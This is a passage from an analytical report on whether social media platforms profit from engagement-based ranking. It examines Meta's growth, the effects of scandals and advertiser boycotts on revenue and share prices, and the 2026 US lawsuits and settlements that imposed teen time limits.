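Pinterest is the best case for restraint. It ranks content partly by signals other than engagement, such as quality ratings, and presents itself as a place to find ideas rather than pass the time. Its number of users has almost tripled since 2017. Between 2021 and 2025, while the larger platforms were rebuilding around short video, its revenue grew by just over 60%, compared with 70% for Meta, 40% for YouTube and 44% for Snap.

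On those numbers, a company that optimizes less aggressively for engagement can keep pace, but Pinterest remains small. Dividing 2025 revenue by the latest user counts gives about $7 for each Pinterest user and $56 for each Meta user, though the gap is exaggerated because Meta counts daily users and Pinterest counts monthly ones. Pinterest is also unusual because people often go there to plan a purchase. An advertisement can therefore be valuable even during a short visit, so the company has less to lose by not prolonging it. Pinterest also still pursues engagement. It predicts what people will click on and save, and it has added short video.

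BeReal was much more restrained. The French app sent everyone one notification a day, gave them two minutes to photograph whatever they were doing, and showed them their friends' pictures. It had no endless feed and, at first, no advertising. BeReal spread rapidly among students in 2022, and Apple named it iPhone app of the year. TikTok copied it within months. Then interest faded, and in 2024 the owners sold the company for €500 million to Voodoo, a maker of mobile games, which introduced advertising. The founders did well, but the restrained version of the product did not last. An app that people open once a day has few chances to become a habit, and BeReal's novelty may have worn off whatever its owners did.

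Mastodon and Bluesky attracted people who disliked what Musk was doing to Twitter. Mastodon is a network of independently run servers that shows posts chronologically, without advertising. It had about 2.5 million monthly users in late 2022 and fewer than a million by 2025. Bluesky offers a chronological feed of followed accounts alongside recommended feeds, including many that users build themselves. It passed 20 million registered accounts in November 2024 and 40 million a year later, but many people who register don't return, and it remained far smaller than X.

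Meta's Threads competed for the same people with a feed that, by default, ranks posts for engagement and recommends strangers. It launched in July 2023 and had reached 500 million monthly users by mid-2026, according to Social Media Today. Threads might have won with almost any feed, because anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps and bring the accounts they followed with them, while Mastodon asked newcomers to choose a server first.

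### Separating ranking from other causes

Meta's success has several other explanations. The court listed six causes of the move to recommended video, and only one was better AI for choosing what to show. Smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. People's friend lists filled up with former classmates they no longer cared about, and users became less willing to post in public. The sixth cause was TikTok's arrival. Most of these changes would have helped any video app, however it ranked videos.

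Network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people join it, gave Facebook a lead long before recommendation dominated its feed. Meta also bought Instagram and WhatsApp, which now have 3 billion monthly users each. In 2018 Facebook launched Lasso, a separate app that copied TikTok, but closed it in 2020. The same idea succeeded as Reels once Meta put it inside Instagram, which already had a billion users.

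Better advertising tools explain much of the revenue. Testimony at the trial attributed the "vast majority" of Meta's projected revenue growth to making advertisements more relevant. The company also tripled advertisements' share of posts in Facebook's mobile feed between 2014 and 2022. Revenue and engagement can diverge, as they did in 2022, when Meta's revenue fell for the first time although its audience was growing. Apple had begun letting iPhone users refuse tracking across apps, which Meta expected to cost it about $10 billion. The advertising market was also weak, and Reels earned less per minute than the feed it was replacing.

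Two experiments on Instagram give a rough idea of how much the feed itself contributed to time spent. Replacing ranked posts with chronological ones in 2020 cut that time by about 10%, and removing Reels cut it by about a third (from 148 to 100). The supply of short videos from strangers may therefore matter more than the order in which a feed shows posts from people someone already follows. But the two can't be fully separated, because people need a recommender system to find anything worth watching among billions of strangers' videos. Neither experiment tested whether Instagram had to recommend by predicted engagement, with as little weight as possible on anything else, for Reels to work.

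It is hard to answer that question from market records either, because almost every large platform adopted engagement ranking and those that didn't were small, new or run without a profit motive. Success may also improve a platform's ranking, since having more users gives it more behavior to learn from. When the FTC offered Meta's high profits as proof of monopoly, Boasberg replied that they could equally come from good advertising technology, successful risky investments or skillful management, and that the agency's experts had not ruled these out. Anyone who cites those profits as proof that engagement maximization is profitable would have to rule out the same explanations.

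## Scandals and advertiser boycotts: effects on use, share prices and revenue

Meta's revenue might have grown even faster since 2017 without the scandals and boycotts. One way to look for such losses is to compare a company's figures just before and just after each episode. The comparison is rough because something else was usually happening at the same time.

| Episode | Annual revenue growth before | Annual revenue growth after |
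|---|---|---|
| YouTube boycott, March 2017 (all of Alphabet, YouTube's owner) | 22% | 21% |
| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 (Facebook) | 49% | 42% |
| Stop Hate for Profit, July 2020 (Facebook) | 11% | 22% |
| Facebook Files, September 2021 (Facebook) | 35% | 20% |
| Advertisers leaving X, from late 2022 (advertising only) | 21% | −51% |

The first four rows use the companies' quarterly results, and "after" means the first full quarter after the news broke. The last row compares X's advertising revenue in 2023 with the year before Elon Musk's takeover, and it is the only row in which revenue fell.

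### Cambridge Analytica

On March 17, 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. A researcher had collected the data through a personality quiz on Facebook and passed it to the firm.

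Facebook's shares fell 18% in seven trading days, from $185 to $152, while the Nasdaq index fell about 6%. The shares had recovered by May 10. Facebook's daily users rose from 1.45 billion in the first quarter to 1.47 billion in the second. They fell by 3 million in Europe, but a strict EU privacy law took effect there in May.

In a Pew Research Center survey that summer, 42% of American Facebook users said they had taken a break from the site of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones. Some of those breaks must have come before the scandal, and most people seem to have returned, since daily use in the United States and Canada did not fall.

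The main penalties took much longer to arrive.

| Claimant | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection regulator | 2018 | £500,000 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | 2019 | $100 million |
| FTC | 2019 | $5 billion |
| Facebook users, in a class action | 2022 | $725 million |
| Six US states | 2026 | $459.2 million |
| New Mexico | 2026, under appeal | $25 billion |

None of these penalties is for ranking posts by engagement. They concern privacy and misleading statements.

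New Mexico's penalty against Meta is so large because the jury counted a violation for each person in a misleading statement's audience. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* reports that jurors found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading, and that the audience for some was the state's whole population of about 2.1 million. The total was 43,899,720 violations, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed about $219 billion. On October 21, 2026, Judge Francis Mathew cut this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

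Meta is appealing. It had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion and argued that the state never proved that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, report that legal experts think the company has a strong case for a reduction. But Hendricks puts the interest at 15% a year until Meta pays, which comes to $3.75 billion for the first year. The six states that settled received an average of about $77 million each, so New Mexico would receive more than 300 times as much by going to trial if the order survives.

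Part of the New Mexico case concerned what people saw on Facebook. The Cato Institute's *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico's $25 Billion Meta Penalty*, which criticizes the judgment as a threat to free expression, reports that jurors found Zuckerberg's statement "We do not profit from misinformation or hate" deceptive. But the violation was the misleading description of the platform, so Meta could avoid repeating it by making fewer promises about harmful posts, without changing how it ranks them.

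### The Facebook Files

Engagement ranking was much more central to the next scandal. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, based on internal papers that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. The articles described staff warnings about the 2018 ranking change and research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. This scandal was the best opportunity for users or investors to punish a company for how it ranked posts.

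Facebook's shares fell by about 14% between the last trading day before the series and October 4, compared with 6% for the Nasdaq. They fell almost 5% on October 4 alone. Haugen had appeared on television the night before, but Facebook's apps also failed for about six hours that day, and technology shares were falling generally. In late September the company had also warned that Apple's new limits on tracking were making it harder to measure whether advertisements worked. All of these events affected the share price, but they happened too close together to separate their effects.

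Use barely changed. The number of people using at least one of the company's apps each day was 2.81 billion in the third quarter, 2.82 billion in the fourth and 2.87 billion in early 2022. Facebook itself lost about a million daily users in the fourth quarter, or about 0.05% of its daily audience. This was its first decline, and it then regained them.

Revenue growth slowed sharply, but probably less because of the leak than because Apple's restrictions were spreading and a surge in online shopping during the pandemic had raised the previous year's figures. No advertiser boycott on the scale of the one in 2020 followed.

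The leak's most expensive consequences may have come through the courts. State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and many states sued in 2023. Their case led to the 2026 settlement over teenagers' mental health. But the leak was not the only cause of the legal action, because 44 attorneys general had already written to Facebook in May 2021 to oppose a version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook suspended that project two weeks after the series began.

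### Reading the share prices

Economists try to isolate the effect of news on a company by removing the part of its share-price movement that the wider market would explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. On the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica reports, Facebook fell by 6.8% and the Nasdaq by 1.8%. If α is zero and β is one, the abnormal return was −5%, a loss of about $27 billion from the company's $538 billion value.

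That was more than five times the FTC's eventual penalty, so investors must have feared something besides a fine of that size, such as new laws or users leaving. Neither had done much damage by May. But with New Mexico's order, the penalties in the table add up to about $31 billion. If the order survives, the first day's loss will look less like an overreaction, though it came eight years earlier and investors could hardly have foreseen this case.

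Share prices respond only to the difference between the news and what investors expected. Facebook's shares rose by 1.8% in July 2019 on reports that the FTC had agreed on a $5 billion penalty. The company had set aside $3 billion for the penalty three months earlier, and the reports removed the risk of something worse.

Meta's shares also rose on the day of the $25 billion order. They were up 2% after the announcement, according to Boston 25 News, and rose about 4% in after-hours trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy*. The after-hours rise came after Meta reported quarterly revenue that beat Wall Street's expectations. Investors had known about the verdict for almost four weeks, and the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, so the order may have come as a relief.

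The penalty is also small relative to Meta's market value. It is about 1.3% of nearly $2 trillion, and a large company's shares can move by that much on an ordinary day. But it equals nearly half of Meta's profit for the first nine months of 2026, by the figures in Teleamazonas' *El año negro de Meta* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the ruling was costly but unlikely to affect Meta's value, The Straits Times reported.

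The largest falls in Meta's share price followed its own forecasts. The shares lost 19% on July 26, 2018, after the company predicted slower growth, and 26% on February 3, 2022, after it reported weak prospects and described competition from TikTok. The scandals may have contributed to the first fall. The finance chief said one of several reasons for the slowdown was that the company was giving users more choice over their privacy, and the company was also spending more on security. A study of only the days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018 would miss any effect on the share price in July.

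Even an accurately measured fall in a company's share price would show only how investors expected its profits to change. The price can recover because investors conclude that the company will not have to do anything differently.

### YouTube in 2017 and Facebook in 2020

In early 2017 *The Times* of London found advertisements for well-known brands on extremist videos. In March the British government suspended its advertising on YouTube, and AT&T, Verizon, Johnson & Johnson and many others followed. Analysts at Nomura estimated that Google could lose $750 million. Alphabet's growth slowed by one percentage point, and YouTube's advertising revenue rose by more than a third the following year. Alphabet did not publish quarterly figures for YouTube at the time, so a dip lasting a few months could have gone unnoticed.

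YouTube gave advertisers more control over where their ads appeared and stopped showing ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In 2018 it raised the threshold to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. Small creators therefore bore much of the cost. The new threshold also gave them another reason to pursue watch time, which YouTube was already using to rank videos.

Three years later, civil-rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP asked companies to stop buying advertisements on Facebook for July 2020 to protest hate speech and misinformation. More than 1,000 advertisers joined the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit. Facebook's shares fell by 8% on June 26, when the consumer-goods company Unilever announced that it would not advertise on Facebook for the rest of the year. The shares had recovered by July 6.

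The pandemic makes the revenue figures hard to interpret. Businesses had cut their advertising in the spring and were increasing it again as shopping moved online, which could explain why Facebook's growth doubled during the boycott. Facebook's figures for the first three weeks of July avoid some of this problem. The company said revenue had grown by about 10% from a year earlier, almost the same rate as in the previous quarter. If the boycott reduced Facebook's revenue, recovering demand from other advertisers made up for most of the loss.

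### The advertisers who left X

Twitter earned $4.7 billion from advertising in the year before Musk bought it, according to AdExchanger's *Is Hollywood Canning Cannes?*, which draws on figures that became public when SpaceX, now X's owner, prepared to sell shares. X earned $2.3 billion in 2023, $1.7 billion in 2024 and $1.8 billion in 2025. Its share of spending on social media advertising fell from 10% to 1%.

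Bell (2026), in *We just got our first real look*, reports that X's advertising revenue was still falling in the second quarter of 2026. At $367 million, it was 14% lower than a year earlier and 66% lower than in the same quarter of 2022, before the takeover. X blames the latest fall on an overhaul of its advertising system.

The large brands came back to X, but with smaller budgets. Digiday's *X's advertiser base is beginning to resemble its pre-Musk era* (2026) lists Comcast, Amazon and Google among the ten largest American advertisers on X. Two others in the top ten, SpaceX and xAI, belong to Musk's group. An analyst quoted in the article thinks brands now use X for events such as the World Cup and no longer consider it essential.

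Twitter's loss of advertisers under Musk is the clearest case of advertisers punishing a platform, but they were not objecting to engagement ranking, which Twitter had used since 2016. Musk cut up to 80% of the staff, including many who worked on safety, and publicly swore at advertisers who wanted more reassurance, according to Social Media Today's *X loses lawsuit alleging advertisers' boycott was politically motivated*. Judging by the user figures, the platform lost a much larger share of its advertising revenue than of its audience.

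### A few large brands or millions of small ones

Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers in the second quarter of 2020, and the 100 largest provided 16% of its revenue. If all 100 had stopped advertising for July, the company would have lost at most 16% of one month's revenue, or about 1.3% of a year's.

The real loss would have been smaller, because Facebook sells advertising space by auction. Suppose a soap company would pay $10 for a place in the feed and a local furniture shop would pay $9. If the soap company leaves, Facebook loses only $1. With millions of bidders, the next offer is usually close to the lost one. On a smaller platform where the next bidder would pay only $3, the same departure would cost $7.

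Small advertisers also find it harder to join a boycott. A shop that gets most of its customers through Instagram would lose sales within days, while a soap manufacturer can move its budget to television with little effect on sales. Twitter depended far more on advertisers like the soap manufacturer. Before the takeover, it told investors that about 85% of its advertising revenue came from brand campaigns, which aim to make a name familiar rather than produce an immediate sale.

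The boycotts also differed in length. Stop Hate for Profit asked most participants to stop advertising for a month, so Facebook could wait for it to end. The advertisers who left X had no agreed return date, and the owner's behavior gave them new reasons to stay away.

### What changed in the feeds

A platform can satisfy advertisers who object to the content around their advertisements by moving the advertisements. Advertisers also want people's attention, so they have little reason to ask for a less absorbing feed. The platforms' concessions reflected this. In 2020 Facebook made two that did not require a new ranking score. It promised to label posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy, and it agreed to an outside audit of its controls on hate speech.

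The Cambridge Analytica scandal did not lead Facebook to change its ranking objective, which it had switched to "meaningful social interactions" two months before the reports. The company responded by restricting outside developers' access to data, and the FTC's 2019 order required new privacy oversight at board level. After the Facebook Files, Instagram introduced reminders to take a break, which users could ignore. Facebook had begun testing a feed with less politics before the leak.

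YouTube is the most plausible exception. In 2019 it began to recommend fewer borderline videos and worked on a measure of "quality watch time", partly to please advertisers. But this came almost two years after the boycott, when journalists were also criticizing YouTube for recommending conspiracy theories. In February 2019, Disney, Nestlé and other advertisers suspended spending over predatory comments on videos of children. YouTube had announced a month earlier that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so this second boycott could have influenced only the later work on quality watch time.

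X lost the most advertising and shows no sign of having stopped pursuing engagement. According to Social Media Today, SpaceX's filing lists "increasing engagement across our users" first among its ways to raise X's revenue.

### The end of coordinated boycotts

When one brand stops advertising on a platform, it gives up customers and barely affects the platform's revenue, so advertisers have more influence when they act together. They gained a way to do that through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers started in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful content.

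In August 2024 X sued the federation and several large companies, claiming that they had illegally withheld billions of dollars in advertising. The federation closed GARM within days. The companies replied that each had decided independently, because of concerns about X's safety. On March 26, 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case permanently, writing that "the very nature of the alleged conspiracy does not state an antitrust claim", according to Reuters' *Musk's X Lawsuit Over Ad Boycott Dismissed* (2026). Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026) reports that X and the federation announced a settlement in July, and that the federation promised never to revive GARM or create anything similar.

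The FTC went further by pursuing the agencies that buy advertising for brands. It accused them of agreeing on common safety standards instead of competing to offer better ones. Omnicom and Interpublic accepted restrictions in 2025 as a condition of their merger. Dentsu, Publicis and WPP settled in April 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, according to CNA's *Big ad agencies settle US FTC probe into alleged boycott*. Havas followed in June, which put all six of the largest agencies under orders, according to the FTC.

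Judge Boyle's ruling and the FTC's settlements are compatible, since X complained about advertisers and the FTC complained about collusion between agencies. But the agencies settled, so no court has ruled on the FTC's theory. Critics quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC and Eight States Settle With Ad Agencies Over Alleged Boycotts* (2026) argue that advertisers and their agents have a free-speech right to choose where to advertise.

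Individual brands can still leave a platform for their own reasons. The April orders last ten years and forbid the agencies to conspire against a publisher over its "news and political or social commentary content", according to Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*. That wording does not clearly cover a boycott over addictive design, but agencies already under an order may still be reluctant to join one.

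## United States lawsuits: verdicts, settlements and payments tied to rivals

With coordinated boycotts largely over, lawsuits have become Americans' main way to penalize a platform for how it holds people's attention. Families, school districts and states have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap over harm to young users. According to the list in Keller's (2026) *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, each of the 50 states has settled with Meta, has won a judgment against it or is still suing it.

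### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. For most of its history, it ended lawsuits over what platforms show their users early in the process. Suppose a girl becomes ill after watching hundreds of videos about extreme dieting, and her parents sue Instagram for showing them to her. The company can answer that other people made the videos and that the law protects its choice to carry them.

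The plaintiffs' lawyers avoided this problem by suing over the product's design. An endless feed, a 2 a.m. alert or a missing parental control could harm the girl regardless of what the videos contained, so the claim doesn't depend on anyone's speech. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. Snap had built the filter itself, and the court held that the duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from policing users' posts.

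The immunity also does not cover a company's own statements, because no user wrote them. The states made both kinds of claim when they sued Meta in October 2023. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), they alleged that Meta had used its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" young people and had repeatedly misled the public. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

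Ranking is the hardest feature to classify because choosing which posts to show someone looks a lot like publishing. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, ruled on each alleged defect separately. She let the families' claims over weak parental controls and age checks proceed, but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, algorithms that promote addictive use and the lack of default time limits. In a later ruling on the states' complaint, the *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss*, she allowed most of the case to proceed but limited its scope. The state court in Los Angeles was less restrictive and let jurors consider features such as endless scrolling, provided that the feature itself had caused the harm.

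A company can therefore lose a design case without any court deciding whether its ranking score was unlawful.

### The verdicts and the school settlement

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman known as KGM in her case against Meta and YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In June the judge refused to order a new trial.

Her trial was a bellwether, a test case that courts hear first to show how similar lawsuits might end. The award was about 0.0003% of Meta's market value of nearly $2 trillion, so any reaction from investors would have been to the pending cases rather than the sum itself.

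New Mexico won much more in its lawsuit over children's safety on Meta's platforms. A jury there had imposed $375 million in penalties a day earlier, on March 24, and the case led to a judgment of about $942 million, separate from the $25 billion privacy penalty. The state had accused Meta of exposing children to sexual predators and misleading the public about the danger. A platform with a chronological feed could do both, so this judgment is weaker evidence than the Los Angeles verdict that Meta was punished for engagement ranking.

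The next test case came from Breathitt County, a small rural school district in eastern Kentucky. It represented more than 1,200 similar lawsuits by school districts, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit*. Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled first, leaving Meta to face trial alone, and then Meta settled too. The four companies agreed to pay a total of $27 million, according to StreamingMeme's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat pay $27 million in Kentucky settlement* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of another outlet's report.

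If all 1,200 districts received as much, the companies would owe about $32 billion. This estimate is rough. The total could be higher because larger districts would ask for more than Breathitt, or lower because defendants may pay extra to keep a test case away from a jury and some of the other lawsuits may fail. Another trial began in Los Angeles in late October.

### How much Meta agreed to pay the states

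The states' bellwether trial opened in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. The parties announced a $17 billion settlement on August 26, when jurors had heard from two whistleblowers and a psychologist and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was due back on the stand. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026).

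Officials gave different figures for the money, and Fortune (2026) compared several announcements by attorneys general. Meta published its own figures in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), and The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn* gives the maximum from the court papers.

| Source | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia attorney general | $12.1 billion | $5 billion | $17.1 billion |
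| Connecticut attorney general | $12.19 billion | — | — |
| Meta | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $18 billion |
| Court papers | — | — | $16.68 billion |

Most of the difference between the states' maximum and Meta's comes from Texas, which reached a separate $1 billion settlement. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) combines the two deals to get about $18 billion. Including Texas would also explain why Meta refers to 52 attorneys general and Keller to 51. The multistate deal alone therefore guarantees a little over $12 billion and could reach about $17.1 billion.

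Adding the $1 billion for Texas and the $459 million that Meta agreed to pay states over Cambridge Analytica brings the total to $18.56 billion. That is close to the $18.59 billion in Meta's third-quarter results, which suggests but doesn't prove that the later figure covers all three. The lower maximum in the court papers is harder to explain.

Meta will pay in annual installments over ten years. Keller calculates that the 51 attorneys general will get an average of about $235 million each, or $333 million if the whole sum falls due. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, while Virginia's share is worth $353 million, according to PBS. Florida, which stayed out of the settlement and is still suing, accused the others of settling for "peanuts".

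### What changes for teenagers and what stays the same

In the participating states and territories, Meta must apply these restrictions to users under 18:

- **Time limit:** two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram together, unless a parent lifts it.
- **Night block:** no feed, stories or videos between midnight and 6 a.m., again unless a parent agrees.
- **Notifications:** muted by default during school hours and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
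- **Prompts:** a reminder after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
- **Appearance and approval:** no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and like counts hidden by default.

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Most of the terms last ten years. Meta also has a year to start telling children, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy, and must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

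Meta's earlier concessions, after Cambridge Analytica, the Facebook Files and the boycotts, left it free to keep people scrolling for as long as it could. Under the time limit, a 15-year-old's feed has to stop after two hours unless a parent agrees otherwise, however well it predicts what the teenager will watch.

Most teenagers may never reach the limit. Instagram's internal milestone for average daily use in 2026 was 46 minutes, although that figure covers users of all ages and leaves out Facebook. But the lawsuits were about heavy users, who account for a disproportionate share of the total time. A teenager who spends three hours a day on the apps would lose an hour.

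In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a cap on use also makes the product less addictive. That effect will probably be small here. Meta's recommender system serves billions of adults whose use isn't capped, so the company has little reason to rebuild it for American teenagers.

The algorithmic feed is still the default, and autoplay stays on until someone turns it off. Teenagers can choose a non-personalized feed, Meta must remind them of it periodically, and parents can require it. In the 2020 experiment, a chronological feed cut time on Instagram by about 10%. If one teenager in ten switched and reacted the same way, total teenage use would fall by about 1%.

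The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, mentions in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meetali Jain, director of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies too heavily on parents and doesn't change the "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance was more pleased, saying young people had been demanding these protections for years, including the power to turn off algorithmic feeds.

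Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the agreement but worried about ways around the parental controls, according to the Daily Journal. A teenager who passes the age checks as an adult avoids every restriction.

An outside auditor, whom Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on, will examine Meta's compliance. The auditor can inspect raw data and internal documents, interview staff and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The audits run for five years, according to Fortune (2026), so the states will have to find violations themselves for the second half of the decade. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, noted that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents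 and outside researchers are therefore unlikely to see whether the limits reduce use.

Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, said the settlement "addresses but does not solve" the problems. He wanted Meta to be responsible for results, such as fewer harmful experiences. That might have required changes to the ranking score, because Meta would have had to change whatever was causing the harm. The settlement instead lets Meta comply by adding limits and controls around the existing feed.

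### The cost compared with revenue

Meta's guaranteed payment of $12.7 billion, spread evenly over ten years, comes to $1.27 billion a year, or 0.63% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The full $18 billion would be 0.9% a year, close to the 1% in the title of Rossini (2026), *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. These shares will shrink if revenue keeps growing. The next table shows how long Meta takes to bring in each sum at its third-quarter 2026 pace.

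| Outcome | Amount | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict (Meta and YouTube) | $6 million | 12 minutes |
| Kentucky school settlement (four companies) | $27 million | 55 minutes |
| New Mexico child-safety judgment | $942 million | 32 hours |
| States' settlement, guaranteed part | $12.1 billion | 17 days |
| States' settlement, maximum | $17.1 billion | 24 days |

The settlement looked more serious in Meta's quarterly accounts. Revenue rose by 26% in the third quarter, but the $9.89 billion legal charge left operating income 37% lower than a year earlier. Without the charge, operating income would have risen by about 11%.

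That charge is smaller than the guaranteed sum, perhaps because money due in ten years is worth less than money due today. At an interest rate of 5%, ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion are worth about $9.8 billion now. If that is how Meta calculated it, the company has already deducted most of the cost from its profits but has yet to pay most of the cash.

Meta also owes the guaranteed part of the settlement regardless of what it does next, so only the court-ordered limits and the lawsuits still to come give it a reason to change. The settlement did not affect the claims of individuals and school districts.

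Meta has said that teenagers bring in less than 1% of its revenue, which would be less than $2 billion a year at the 2025 level. The guaranteed payment therefore equals at least 63% of Meta's yearly revenue from teenagers. This is a modest expense for Meta as a whole, though it would be a crushing penalty for a company that served only teenagers.

However, the 1% figure understates what teenagers are worth to Meta, because someone who joins Instagram at 13 may stay for decades and, as an adult, see ads that earn the company far more. Internal documents about winning "tweens" suggest that Meta thought this way, at least in 2018.

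### The contingent payment step by step

About 30% of the money depends on Meta's competitors. It is easy to get the direction wrong, particularly from headlines about Meta "holding back" money. Meta pays more if its rivals accept comparable terms and less if they refuse. The arrangement works like this:

1. Meta pays the guaranteed sum and applies the two-hour limit and the midnight-to-6 a.m. block, whatever its rivals do.
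2. The states try to get similar commitments from the rivals, through lawsuits or negotiation.
3. By Meta's account, YouTube and TikTok must both adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks. Each must also pay a sum equal to Meta's contingent $5.3 billion.
4. If they do, Meta owes the states the remaining $5.3 billion, half of it tied to YouTube's payment and half to TikTok's.
5. Meta's own rules then tighten as well. The daily limit falls to one hour, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

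If the rivals never agree, Meta keeps the $5.3 billion and the looser limits.

Accounts differ on whether Snapchat counts as one of the rivals in Meta's settlement. Meta names only YouTube and TikTok, as does Stateline's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Bansal and Hendrix, who quote the settlement's requirement of "substantively equivalent obligations", include Snapchat's owner, Snap. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, also lists Snapchat and told all three services, "You're next." Both could be right if Snap has to accept the limits but Meta's payment depends only on YouTube and TikTok.

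The states have a strong incentive to pursue Meta's rivals. If YouTube and TikTok each paid $5.3 billion, the states would collect that $10.6 billion plus another $5.3 billion from Meta, or 50 cents more for every dollar the rivals paid. Keller calls this a bounty that a corporation pays state officials for imposing particular rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it.

The rivals have less reason to go first. If TikTok accepted a one-hour limit before YouTube did, TikTok would be stricter than both YouTube and Meta, because Meta's limit would presumably stay at two hours until the conditions were met. TikTok would then face the problem the clause is supposed to solve, unless its agreement had a similar condition.

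### TikTok's settlement with Alabama

In September, TikTok settled with Alabama's attorney general for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Meta's extra payment depends instead on what its competitors do.

Alabama is also part of Meta's settlement, so the two deals give it conflicting incentives. It receives more from Meta if TikTok accepts strict limits, and more from TikTok if other states accept TikTok's terms. Keller finds those terms weaker than Meta's, although some of the wording is identical. The average attorney general could receive about $98 million from Meta's contingent payment, only half of which depends on TikTok. Alabama's share may differ, but TikTok's offer of $183.8 million is probably the stronger incentive.

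TikTok's weaker product terms look like a greater obstacle to meeting Meta's conditions than money, since those conditions require comparable limits as well as payments. If all 51 attorneys general received what Alabama got up front, TikTok would pay $5.9 billion, more than the $5.3 billion Meta requires. However, Alabama may have received an unusually large payment because it settled first, so the others could receive less.

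Keller also objects to how officials and companies made the two agreements. Congress has passed no law on the subject, and the First Amendment bars many of the laws that states have proposed and many of the claims that attorneys general have brought. Officials can obtain the same restrictions through a private settlement, without a vote. Gonzalez Rogers's 2023 ruling partly supports this objection, because the time limits Meta has now accepted are among the things she said the families could not sue over.

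The people subject to the new rules, including teenagers, had no real chance to challenge them. TikTok's agreement was especially hard to scrutinize because the parties filed it at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon and the official copy was not searchable. Keller thinks the commitments may or may not make children safer but have major downsides for free expression, privacy and competition. For example, a platform can't restrict teenagers without estimating everyone's age.

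Her objection would apply even if the limits worked well. Defenders of the settlements can reply that Gonzalez Rogers reviewed Meta's settlement and that the alternative might have been years of appeals with no limits.

### Fair terms for Meta or a burden on its rivals

Meta argues that its rivals should also be bound because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." On this reading, the contingent payment rewards the states for extending the rule to the whole industry, which protects teenagers better and stops competitors from profiting from Meta's compliance. According to Politis' *Meta Settlement Ties Bigger Payout to Rivals' Cooperation*, The New York Times described the clause as a way to keep rivals from gaining an advantage.

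The evidence on switching partly supports Meta. In the payment experiment by Goodman and colleagues, participants who gave up time on Instagram spent 71% of it on other apps. But they could use their phones at any hour, whereas the night block starts at midnight, when some teenagers will open TikTok and others will go to sleep. Meta has previously used the ease of switching to defeat the FTC's monopoly claim.

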